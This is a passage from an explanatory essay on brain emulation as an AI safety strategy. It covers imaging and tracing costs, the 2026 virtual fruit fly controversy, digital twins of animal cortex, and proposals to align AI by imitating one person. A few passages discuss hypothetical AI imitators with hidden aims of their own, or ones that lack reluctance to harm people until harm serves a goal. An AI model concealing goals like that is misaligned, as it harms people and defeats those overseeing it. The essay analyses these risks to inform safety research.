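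Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers infuse it with a gel that swells in water and pulls the structures apart until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish them. They can also stain particular proteins, so the images show some chemistry as well as shape. LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, expands tissue about 16-fold in each direction and resolves details of roughly 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth, which is enough to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex. But no one has tried expansion microscopy on anything close to the size of a human brain, and uneven swelling remains unsolved at that scale.

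The published speeds give a rough idea of the size of the job. The LICONN team imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours. A microscope running all year would therefore cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so:

1,200,000 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 900,000 microscope-years

Faster optics would help enormously. LICONN collects 17 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. A system called ExA-SPIM collects 946 million, which is about 56 times as many:

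900,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years

That would take 16,000 microscopes running for one year, or 1,600 running for ten, which is a large but not absurd industrial project.

The lower figure, which depends on the division by 56, assumes that someone can combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution, which nobody has demonstrated. ExA-SPIM reached its speed on tissue expanded only fourfold, with an effective resolution of 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth. The smallest volume it can resolve is more than 2,000 times as large as LICONN's, so its images are far too coarse for tracing densely packed neurons. The ExA-SPIM developers are working on a lens that should resolve 50 to 150 nanometres with greater tissue expansion, which would close much, but not all, of the gap.

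Neither figure includes failed samples or repeated staining. Each extra round of imaging to find more proteins would add about as much work again. Handling the tissue would also be daunting, because a whole human brain expanded 16-fold in each direction would fill about five cubic metres.

For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 electron microscopes could scan a human brain in ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years. Expansion microscopy as demonstrated is therefore about three times slower per machine than electron microscopy. Its supporters reasonably expect cheaper instruments, better chemistry and faster optics, but its speed advantage is still a forecast.

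### Tracing the wiring

Tracing turns the images into a connectome. Software follows each neuron through the stack, but it may break one neuron into several pieces or join separate neurons, so people then correct its mistakes. Schons estimates that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches.

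Proofreading a neuron in a one-cubic-millimetre sample of human cortex took experts more than 3.5 hours. At that rate, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

Progress on this bottleneck is faster than on any other part of the pipeline. In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing system that checks whether a proposed neuron has the shape of a real one. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. E11 Bio, a non-profit, tries to make neurons easier to tell apart before they are traced. Its researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, so that each neuron makes its own combination, something like a coloured barcode. In a sample of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate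 than using a single colour.

Even an 80-fold reduction would leave nearly two million person-years of proofreading for a human brain, so a human connectome requires almost complete automation. Storage is also a problem, because the raw images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives, though compression could reduce this a lot.

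Cost per neuron is a fairly good measure of progress. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100, a 165-fold drop in about forty years. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. The human target is 10,000 times lower than the zebrafish cost, which is for the small neurons of a baby fish.

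### Fitting the functional model

To simulate a brain from its connectome, modellers need an equation for each neuron and values for the equation's parameters. This step uses the connectome, any molecular labels and the activity recordings to produce a program that calculates brain activity at each moment from the activity just before it.

The simplest widely used neuron that fires spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V follows the equation

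τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + input

where V₀ is the resting voltage and τ sets how quickly the neuron returns to it. Incoming signals push V up or down. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) used neurons of this type to model an entire adult fly brain. They set the effect of neuron j on neuron i to

wᵢⱼ = W × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. W is one number for the whole brain and was the only parameter they fitted. They chose W so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a feeding neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared the model with 164 experimental findings, mostly about feeding and grooming, and it was right 91% of the time.

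This is an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number, and it is probably the best evidence that wiring alone can reveal a lot about function. But the model's neurons are inactive until someone stimulates them, and the model leaves out direct electrical connections between cells and nearly all neuromodulation.

Signals between neurons in the worm's head often flow differently from what the anatomy predicts, because some signalling happens outside synapses. Randi and colleagues (2023) found this by activating the neurons with light and measuring how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. Fitting more parameters does not automatically correct a model's predictions, because many different settings can produce similar activity. Modellers can narrow the possibilities by switching particular neurons on or off in a living animal and checking whether the model responds in the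 same way.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose to work out how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both in the same individual, and then use the results to predict the behaviour of neurons in mammals from scans. Schons calls this kind of inference speculative and surprisingly neglected given how much depends on it. Machine learning may fill some of the gaps, but the models have to be trained on the same scarce data.

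Schons expects the first emulations, built from data pooled across many animals, to be generic rather than copies of individuals with their own memories and personalities. Generic emulations would be fine for testing drugs but not for the safety argument, because a generic human would have no track record.

### Plasticity and frozen emulations

Plasticity is the hardest part of the functional model. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for less than a second, others change over hours, and over days and weeks the brain grows new connections and removes old ones. The slower changes depend on long chains of molecular events in which the cell switches on genes and makes new proteins. Stress, sleep, hormones and drugs affect these changes.

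A destructive scan cannot show how a synapse changes, because that takes at least two observations and the first scan destroys the synapse. Researchers could scan one brain before learning and a different brain after, but the two would also differ for other reasons. Even in *C. elegans*, whose nervous system is unusually uniform, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

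Microscopes that work on living tissue can image the same place repeatedly, but they cover only small, shallow regions and cannot follow the synapses of a whole brain. Neurons in a dish allow careful repeated experiments, but they may not behave as they do in an animal. Modellers have plasticity rules that reproduce the results of particular laboratory protocols, but they don't know whether the rules hold for ordinary experience. Zanichelli and colleagues list no substantial plasticity dataset for larval zebrafish, which are otherwise among the best-studied animals in the field.

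Most models therefore leave the connections fixed. Such an emulation of a person, if it otherwise worked, would have that person's knowledge, skills and old memories, at least as far as synapses store them. It could recognise a face or answer a question. Activity circulating through its neurons might let it hold a thought for seconds or perhaps minutes. It could not remember a conversation afterwards, learn a new technique or get used to its situation.

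If anything, Dalrymple's comparison with H.M. understates how impaired a fully frozen emulation would be, because H.M. could still learn physical skills with practice and the emulation could not. The emulation might compensate by keeping notes, much as language models do useful work with fixed weights by rereading the text in front of them. But a language model can take in a very long document all at once, while the emulation would have to read it line by line and would forget the beginning long before reaching the end.

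Freezing does have one advantage for safety, because operators could restore the same state before every task and know that the emulation's character had not changed since the last one. But a frozen emulation would lack most of what makes an uploaded researcher useful.

### Progress in five species

Zanichelli and colleagues compare work on five animals. An animal's number of neurons is a poor guide to how far the work on it has come, because each animal makes some steps easier and others harder.

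| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Largest recordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons | 136 neurons in a simulated body, crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brains scanned, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain, slowly | Single circuits, including one that holds a simulated fish steady in a current |
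| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete brain and nerve cord | Most of the brain by volume, without separating every cell | Whole brain with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million neurons | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | About 100 neurons per probe | All 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring |

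The connectome of the worm C. elegans has been available for forty years, but nobody has built a convincing emulation of the animal, so a wiring diagram is not enough. The best worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates a closed loop in which the worm's movements change what it senses. But it includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, cannot learn, and reproduces only one behaviour, a zigzag crawl along a chemical gradient.

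Larval zebrafish are transparent, which makes them the best prospect for matching structure with function. A team from Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. The team then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Schons wrote that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Modellers would then have, for the first time in a vertebrate, a nearly whole-brain recording and a wiring diagram from the same animal.

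The fruit fly has the most complete wiring map. FlyWire, a large consortium, published a connectome of a female brain in 2024, and in 2025 Janelia finished one that covers a male's brain and ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Janelia had begun this work in 2008 and spent nearly a decade of it improving its electron microscopes, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026).

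Current mouse projects aim to map volumes of 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 to 3% of the brain. Schons thinks recent advances could make it possible to map the whole mouse brain in about five years, while the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years.

The human entry in the table is a simulation of 86 billion neurons, which a team at Fudan University ran on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors at about 1/120 of real speed. The team estimated the connections from MRI scans, which are far too coarse to show single cells, let alone synapses. The simulation was a useful test of the hardware, but it was nowhere near a copy of anyone's mind.

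### The virtual fly of March 2026

The last two steps are connecting the model to a body and validating it. A brain model needs a body because brains work in loops, with each movement changing what the animal senses next. Validation then measures how closely the model matches the animal. The field has no agreed test for this, as a demonstration in 2026 made clear.

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had created "a real uploaded animal". A video showed a virtual fly walking across sand, cleaning its antennae and then eating a slice of banana, while a simulated brain flickered beside it. Millions of people saw the claim. Two days later the company published a much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

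The engineers had joined three published models. The brain model was the one by Shiu and colleagues. The visual system came from Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), who had trained a network with the fly's visual wiring to detect motion. The body was NeuroMechFly, an 87-joint physics simulation based on X-ray scans of a real fly.

The combined system runs in steps of 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons.
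2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The software reads a few output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands.
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the commands, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model played a small part in controlling the fly. Two types of neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, steered the fly, and another called oDN1 set its forward speed. A few more triggered grooming, and MN9 triggered feeding. Real flies have more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and thousands more in the nerve cord that turn those commands into leg movements. Eon left out the nerve cord and produced the walking with controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate real flies. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

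The engineers also called the visual activity in the video somewhat "decorative", because it had little effect on what the fly did. They said that they had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the model had no hunger, hormones or learning. Andregg had acknowledged in the original announcement that the fly could not form long-term memories. Measured against the seven dimensions, the model does well on connectivity and the number of neurons but has almost no plasticity or neuromodulation.

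Andregg also said the fly had a "behavior accuracy" of 91%. Shiu and colleagues had reported the same figure two years earlier for the brain model without a body. It seems to describe how well that model predicted the results of laboratory experiments, not how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matched a real fly's.

Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and was an adviser to Eon, objected publicly despite having long advocated uploading. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Hayworth as saying he had privately advised the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. In a longer statement, Hayworth said that the field still lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and molecularly, and that completing one would take many years, possibly decades.

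Other critics focused on what the video could prove. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that replacing the connectome with a short script that tells the fly to groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even random signals into plausible steps, so the fly may behave realistically even if the brain model is bad. The foundation wants validation to compare the model's internal activity with that of real flies, for instance by checking for the activity pattern that flies use to track their heading.

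Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington soon made the same point more vividly. They connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of *C. elegans* and trained a network to translate signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked, and they called the result a "digital sphinx", according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs, so a walking program in the worm's connectome cannot explain the result.

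How much this counts against Eon depends on how the company linked brain to body. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by trial and error, whereas Eon's own account describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's account is right, the sphinx is not an exact parallel, but the walking was still not a good reason to be impressed. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests a better test, replacing the connectome with random wiring to see whether the behaviour persists. Eon's post does not include this comparison. Until someone makes it, the 164 predictions from 2024 remain the stronger evidence for the brain model.

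Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying that there are different levels of uploading. The essay replies that, by this standard, the 2024 brain model would already have been a partial upload, as would any model that uses some real anatomy. The choice of word matters because the safety argument expects an upload to provide grounds for trust that the virtual fly does not provide.

Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, largely accepts the criticism. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system is not a full copy of a fly and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Eon is now drafting a framework to specify how faithful an emulation is, and Carboncopies is developing a public challenge to test brain emulation methods.

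## Cheaper emulations learned from behaviour and coarse brain data

A lo-fi emulation is a neural network trained to imitate a person or animal without mapping its brain, which avoids the steps that make full emulation so slow. Engineers record what the person or animal senses, what it does and, where they can, some of its brain activity, and train the network to predict each moment of the recording from the moments before it. They then run the network on its own predictions and hope that it acts as the original would have.

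In symbols, let s be what the subject senses, a what it does, and b whatever brain activity the recording captures. The network learns

P(aₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | s, a and b up to time t)

Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way. The proposals differ mostly in how much brain data they use. Without any, the result is a simulation, not an emulation. Supporters add brain data in the hope that training the network to reproduce brain activity as well as behaviour will make it work more like the brain.

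### Behaviour and text alone

The cheapest version, "sideloading", needs no laboratory. Someone gives a large language model a very long prompt about a person and asks it to respond as that person would. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a developer of open-source sideloading tools calls the results surprisingly good. They may well be, but nearly all of the mechanism that produces the answers belongs to the language model, and the prompt only steers it.

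Researchers can also train a model directly on behaviour. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), a review of large AI models in brain science, describes Centaur as the first large-scale model trained to predict human decisions across many kinds of experiment. Centaur was not designed to forecast what a particular person will do outside an experiment.

The mouse project that came sixth in the Oxford vote of 2023 was more ambitious. As Foresight Institute describes it, the team would go through these steps:

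1. Record video and audio of a mouse throughout its life.
2. Use machine learning to infer the structure of an artificial network that would behave as the mouse did.
3. Run that network as a virtual twin.
4. Scan the mouse's connectome to check that the twin and the animal are functionally equivalent.

The main test would compare how the model of a two-year-old mouse and the living mouse react to new tasks. Those comparisons would have to come before the scan, which destroys the brain. To save money, the team might scan only selected parts of the brain at high resolution. Foresight Institute lists Jacob Cannell and the writer Gwern Branwen among those interested in taking part.

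New tasks are a good test because a model that had only memorised the mouse's habits would fail them. The plan's weak point is the second step, which assumes that a suitable AI model exists and that the recordings contain enough information to fit it. They may not, because a laboratory mouse spends most of its two years doing a small number of things.

### Adding EEG and fMRI

Two common methods record human brain activity without surgery. EEG measures electrical activity through the scalp, which gives good timing but only a rough location. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, which show location much better but lag seconds behind the neurons' activity.

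Branwen proposed in 2018 to use such recordings as training data for AI. In *WBE and DRL*, which credits a pseudonymous Reddit commentator called starspawn0 with spotting the approach, Branwen argues that people had overlooked a large middle ground between building AI from scratch and copying a brain neuron by neuron. The central recipe, "brain imitation learning", borrows from methods that teach a network to learn new tasks quickly:

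1. Show a set of images to many people while recording their brains.
2. Take one person's recordings and train a "seed" network to match them.
3. Adjust the seed so that it matches such recordings better, and repeat with the next person.

After training on enough people, the seed should have learned whatever general method all the brains share, and should adapt quickly to a new one. Branwen's stated aim is to imitate brains in general, without copying anyone in particular. Like a generic emulation, the result would have no track record. Branwen suspected that simpler methods with more data would usually do as well. But because the approach avoids the scanning problem, Branwen thought it could plausibly produce AGI long before anyone emulated a whole brain, and suggested that people concerned about AI risk should consider this possibility.

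Branwen's later proposal, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, returns to copying individuals (an AUNN is a type of neural network). It starts from the problem that most brain datasets contain one kind of data from one animal. For example, the single-neuron recordings come from one mouse, the EEG from another and the connectome slices from a third. Some combinations are impossible to collect from the same animal, because a laboratory that kills a mouse as a pup cannot record its EEG in old age.

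Branwen would give each brain region its own module and train it on whatever local data exist. Coarse measurements such as EEG would serve as a target for the whole brain, and training would adjust the connections between modules until the whole model reproduced them. After training on many subjects, the engineers would specialise the model to one person, scanning the regions that most distinguish that person until the budget ran out. Branwen admits to "furiously handwaving" about the whole-brain targets. They are the hard part, because many different wirings could produce the same EEG.

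Large projects have since begun to collect this kind of data from humans, though for medicine and basic science. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a model that predicts how the human brain responds to almost any sight or sound, at 70 times the resolution of similar models. Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) announced the first group of researchers chosen, from 58 applications, for an open programme with Meta and the Université de Montréal. The foundation has put $5 million into gathering and sharing human brain scans that others could use to train a general model.

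The most detailed plan, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), sets out ten research campaigns, each adding a new area of mental function to one model. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Researchers record them with a 7-tesla MRI scanner, which resolves detail of about a millimetre, and separately with wearable sensors that measure the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. They will train the model on data from different people, instruments and tasks, then test it on held-back conditions and other laboratories' data, and compare it with simpler models. Private donors are funding the project, and the institute reports that the scientists plan to collect the data over five years.

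The team's boldest hypothesis, "super-resolution", is that a model forced to match the scanner data, the magnetic recordings and the person's behaviour together will capture finer detail than any of them, rivalling recordings from electrodes inside the brain. If true, this would greatly help lo-fi emulation. But it would be difficult to achieve, because a cubic millimetre of human brain holds roughly 70,000 neurons on average, and the scanner gives one slowly changing number for all of them. Recordings from surgical patients with implanted electrodes would be a fair test of whether the extra detail is real.

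### Dense recordings from many neurons

The best results so far come from mice, whose neurons researchers can film individually. Wang, Fahey and colleagues built a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which processes what the animal sees (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*). According to SynBioBeta's *Digital Twins of Mouse Brains Could Rewrite Neuroscience*, the researchers recorded more than 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching action films such as *Mad Max*, chosen because movement strongly activates a mouse's visual system.

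The network takes in the video and the mouse's eye position, running and pupil size, and predicts the activity of neurons in several visual areas. Most of the network is a core that all the mice share, so fitting it to a new mouse takes little extra data. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the model can predict how tens of thousands of neurons will respond to new videos and images, and can infer some of the neurons' anatomical features. Andreas Tolias, who led the work, expects people to eventually build digital twins of at least parts of the human brain.

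The model's success on new kinds of image is the best evidence for the lo-fi idea, because it shows that a network can learn something about a brain that holds beyond the training data. But the experimenters give the model the film and the mouse's movements at every step, so it doesn't have to predict where the mouse will look or whether it will run. It predicts only responses that follow their causes within a fraction of a second.

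*OmniMouse* (2026) describes a more flexible model trained on far more data, from 323 recordings of 73 mice and more than 2.3 million neurons. It can predict a neuron's activity from what the mouse sees, from other neurons or from past activity, and it can infer the mouse's behaviour from its brain signals. Its predictions kept improving with more data, but enlarging the network beyond a moderate size did not help. Tolias's team is also training networks of about a billion parameters on what an animal sees, what its neurons do and how it behaves, according to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*. If data are the bottleneck, though, lo-fi emulation may not stay cheap, because researchers have to record every minute of brain activity, whereas language models could learn from existing text.

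*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports digital twins of neurons in monkeys, whose brains are closer to ours. The twins predict how individual neurons respond to still images. The researchers kept only neurons for which predicted and average measured responses had a correlation above 0.4. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 84% of neurons met this threshold, but only 52% did in V4, a later area. The researchers used different networks for the two areas, so the gap doesn't prove that later stages are harder to model. The threshold is also fairly low, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in a neuron's average response.

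A good score also doesn't establish how a model gets its answers. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared several twins of mouse V1 that had the same training data and objective but different network designs. Accuracy was only a partial guide to how the models represented images internally. Two twins could therefore predict a mouse's neurons well and still differ in ways that matter when someone uses them outside the experiment.

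All of these models work within a recording session, and none is meant to predict what an animal will do the next day.

### From a piece of cortex to a whole animal

Catalin Mitelut, one of the grant recipients who spoke at Berkeley, wants to model natural behaviour over much longer periods. Mitelut's summary of the talk, in *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, describes a plan to combine precise recordings of behaviour with neural data and work out how little brain activity researchers need to record. Researchers would then use a "Turing test for agency" to judge whether the model reproduces the animal's natural behaviour accurately enough. Mitelut began a multi-year project at New York University to record freely behaving rodents for weeks at a time, which at least produces the right kind of data for studying slow changes.

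Companies see commercial value in such recordings. Netholabs, a British start-up, records brains and behaviour over long periods. According to one profile, its ultimate goal is to find scaling laws for brain emulation and human uploading. On its own site, the company says it is building "general intelligence at biological efficiency", with better robots and AI among the benefits. The same recordings could be used for either emulation or more capable AI.

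Mineault and colleagues give the fullest account of how someone might go from recordings to a complete virtual animal, which they call an embodied digital twin:

1. Start with a model of the senses, such as the twin of the mouse visual cortex.
2. Train a network on brain activity and behaviour to predict the next moment from the past.
3. Connect the network to a simulated body in a simulated world, so that its movements change what it senses.
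4. Train it further in that world on situations the recordings cover poorly, through imitation or reinforcement learning, which rewards success.

Parts of this already exist. Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats moved. The network's internal activity closely resembled activity in the real rats' movement circuits, although its builders had not copied those circuits. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (Leonardis, Nagamori and colleagues, 2025) applies imitation learning to a mouse's reaching movements, as part of a platform for modelling body and brain together.

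The available data also limit this approach. Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of freely available neural recordings, but the largest share of those hours is EEG from electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. Recordings of single neurons in animals came to about 3.3 million neuron-hours, equivalent to recording all 70 million neurons of one mouse brain for less than three minutes. The ten largest datasets supplied more than 94% of the neuron-hours in the main archive.

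Researchers may not need to record every neuron, because neurons tend to be active together in patterns. Mineault and colleagues estimate that about 30 independent patterns describe most of the measurable activity in *C. elegans*, about a tenth of its neuron count. For mice, their estimates range from about 10,000 to about a million patterns. Even a million is a small fraction of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons, so recording a well-chosen sample might be enough. But with a hundredfold range, the necessary sample size is very uncertain, and the estimates come from animals doing a limited number of things.

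Their proposed final test is the "embodied Turing test", in which judges try to tell the virtual animal from a real one in many environments, including ones it was not trained in. They would also check whether the virtual animal learns, and fails to learn, as the real one does.

### Imitating one person as an alignment plan

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, published in 2025, proposes using lo-fi emulation to align powerful AI with one person at a time. Its author thinks that someone's values may be about as complex as their mind, so a program that reliably acts on a person's behalf probably has to contain something close to an emulation of them. If nobody can scan the person's brain, the program has to learn this emulation from their behaviour.

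The plan tries to answer an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. He argues that to do well in training, an imitator must assign probabilities to everything a person might do next, which is harder than behaving like that person. He compares the imitator to an alien actress who must be smarter than the people she plays and may have aims of her own. The author accepts the argument but replies that predicting a person is harder than behaving like them only when the person is hard to predict. If the network also sees the person's brain activity, the next action may be almost certain, and predicting the person is then about as hard as being them.

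The training would go roughly like this:

1. Record one person's actions together with rich brain and other bodily data.
2. Train a new network to predict each action from these data. This is easy at first, because the brain signals show a choice that the person has practically made.
3. Give the network older and older brain data, so that it can't just read off the decision and has to learn how the person reaches it.
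4. Run the finished network without the person, as fast as the available computers allow.

The essay insists on training from scratch and warns strongly against adapting a large existing model. A new network probably won't begin much smarter than the person, even if the other precautions fail. Sideloading instead starts from a language model that already knows far more than the person it imitates.

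The biggest obstacle, according to the author, is that the data must include everything outside the person that affects the person's actions, so that the network only has to predict the person. Suppose the person trades shares and the recording leaves out the prices. To predict the next order, the network would have to learn to predict the market, which the person can't do. It might become a very good forecaster that happens to produce human-looking trades.

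Older brain data make this condition harder to meet. Hardly anything new can reach a person in a tenth of a second, but if the brain data are a day old, the recording has to cover everything the person saw, heard and read during that day. The author concludes that the learning would need a very carefully constructed environment and is not sure how difficult this is. I suspect that controlling the environment more tightly would also make the recordings less informative about how the person behaves elsewhere.

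Commenters on the essay raised the more general problem that networks often fail when conditions differ from their training, and one saw little progress on it. The author replied that generalisation is improving and that theorists now understand it better. Where the problem can't be solved, the author hopes to make the network's abilities fail along with its values. This second reply is more useful, because an imitator that becomes incompetent in strange situations is much less dangerous than one that stays competent but loses its concern for people.

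### How much behaviour reveals about a person

Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 50 years, at about 10 bits of information per word, produces around 3 billion bits. If each of the brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses takes 100 bits to describe, describing them all takes nearly 6 million times as many. Recorded conversation can't close this gap, though video and brain scans would narrow it.

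Branwen has a good reply to this, which is that most of what is in one brain is also in the others, because people have almost identical genomes, learn about the same world and do similar things. A model that had already learned the common part would need only the differences, which Branwen puts at a few million letters of DNA and a few megabytes of personal history. If that is right, 3 billion bits could be plenty.

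Which bits they were would still matter, because even a lifetime of recordings would probably leave out the situations people worry about most. The model would fill those gaps with what people generally do, or with whatever its training happened to favour. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means for a brain model. Brown also worries that people could hand over their agency to a digital model that is not really them.

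### Seconds and days

A year of continuous recording contains about 31 million seconds but only 52 weeks. A network therefore gets millions of examples of what a person does in the next second, but very few of how that person changes over a week or a month. The slow changes matter most for trust, since they include losing patience, taking up a cause or becoming corrupt.

Errors also build up once the network runs on its own predictions. A model might be indistinguishable from a person for 30 seconds and then drift, especially if it learns from experience differently from the brain. One commenter on the uploading essay noted that ordinary people drift too, and that a fast copy would soon differ from its original. The author answered that people usually endorse the ways their values change. That is a fair defence if the copy matures as the person would have, but not if it changes because its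 model of the person is wrong.

Some uses need only short-term accuracy. The author suggests running an emulation twenty seconds ahead of its living original, to warn that person about a step in their reasoning that they would soon regret. Nobody would have to trust the model for longer than that. It would help a human researcher think but could not replace one.

Drift is also a problem for distillation, which means training a smaller network that needs less compute to imitate a full emulation. The full emulation would be unusually well suited to this, because engineers could record every simulated neuron. If they trained the small network region by region on this activity, it might learn the emulation's immediate reactions with fairly little compute. To learn how the person's beliefs develop over years, however, it would need recordings of the emulation living through those years. If the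 emulation is conscious, this means putting someone through years of experience to produce training data. If the engineers used only the emulation's outward behaviour, the small network would have the same weaknesses as any other lo-fi copy, even though the emulation itself was faithful.

### What fills the gaps

Opponents of emulation research argue that every gap filled by machine learning weakens the case for trusting the result. Engineers can easily measure whether a model is useful, but it is much harder to measure whether it is human in the ways that matter. Training a half-finished emulation until it works is therefore much more likely to produce something that works than something that does what the brain does. The result mixes human parts with alien ones, and there is evidence of good character only for the human parts.

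The argument is especially strong for lo-fi emulation, which relies on machine learning for nearly everything. For example, the last step in building an embodied digital twin is reinforcement learning in a virtual world. This would make the twin more capable in situations its original never faced, but the engineers would set the rewards, so some of the twin's motives would come from them.

Mineault and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that brain data narrow the range of possible intelligent systems. Many different systems could behave intelligently, but only a small proportion would be safe for people. A system that must also reproduce neural activity, control a body and perhaps match a real connectome has fewer ways to be intelligent, and those that remain may be more human. The researchers cite experiments in which richer data or a connectome made models generalise more robustly,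 but they also say that the premise needs careful examination and that nobody has a precise theory of when such simulations stay stable. The experiments support part of the claim, since they show that constraints can make predictions more reliable, but current digital twins can't show whether the same constraints preserve someone's conscience.

### A working cortex without the rest

Lo-fi methods may also copy some parts of the brain much better than others. The cortex is fairly uniform, so a method that works in one area may work in the next, and engineers can easily test whether a model of it solves problems. The drives behind affection, guilt and anger depend heavily on the hypothalamus and brainstem, the "steering subsystem", which contain many small, specialised groups of cells. EEG picks up little activity from these deep regions, and many of the groups are too small for a millimetre-scale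 scanner to separate. It is also harder to check whether a model gets angry at the right times than whether it can solve a puzzle.

The digital twins of mice and monkeys described above all model visual cortex, for good practical reasons. If progress continues in the same order, the first useful lo-fi emulation could have a person's abilities but only a crude version of what made that person kind, in which case the usual argument for uploads would no longer apply.

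A network that predicts a kind person's behaviour well has to represent that kindness somehow, so supporters can argue that the missing circuits leave traces in the data. This may be enough for everyday purposes, but the network would have learned when the person is kind without necessarily acquiring the motivation behind the kindness. Testers would notice within minutes if the model could no longer do arithmetic, but they might not notice that it lacked a reluctance to hurt people until hurting them would help it achieve a goal.

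## Training conventional AI on brain data

The most modest brain-based proposal does not require copying a person. It keeps today's neural networks and uses brain recordings as an extra training signal. Engineers show a network the same pictures or stories that researchers presented to people or animals while recording their brains, then adjust the network until its internal activity matches the recordings better. Proponents hope that a network that processes the world more as people do will also make judgments more like theirs.

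The training objective usually has two parts:

L = L_task + λ·L_brain

L_task is the ordinary loss, which measures how badly the network does its job, such as predicting the next word or naming the object in a picture. L_brain measures how badly the network's internal activity matches the brain recordings. To calculate it, engineers often add a small readout layer that predicts the recorded brain activity from the network's activity, then compare the prediction with the recording. Another method compares patterns of similarity, so that if a brain responds similarly to two pictures, the network should too. The weight λ sets how much L_brain counts. If λ is zero, the network trains as usual, and if λ is very large, the network may match the brain but get worse at its job.

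### Which routes could improve ordinary AI

Mineault and colleagues sort the field into eight proposals. They ask whether each one helps with robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (doing what people mean) or assurance (letting people check that the system works as intended), or whether it aims to simulate a human mind. Four of the eight would improve more or less conventional networks:

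- Reverse-engineering the senses would use digital twins of animals' sensory systems to find out why brains are hard to fool, and build the answer into AI. This is aimed at robustness.
- Fine-tuning on brain data, or on detailed behavioural data, is aimed at specification and robustness.
- An "evolutionary curriculum" would train AI in stages that follow evolutionary history, from sensing and moving to abstract thought, so that its mistakes look less alien. This is aimed at specification.
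- Interpretability research would borrow methods from neuroscience to work out what artificial networks are doing, which helps with assurance.

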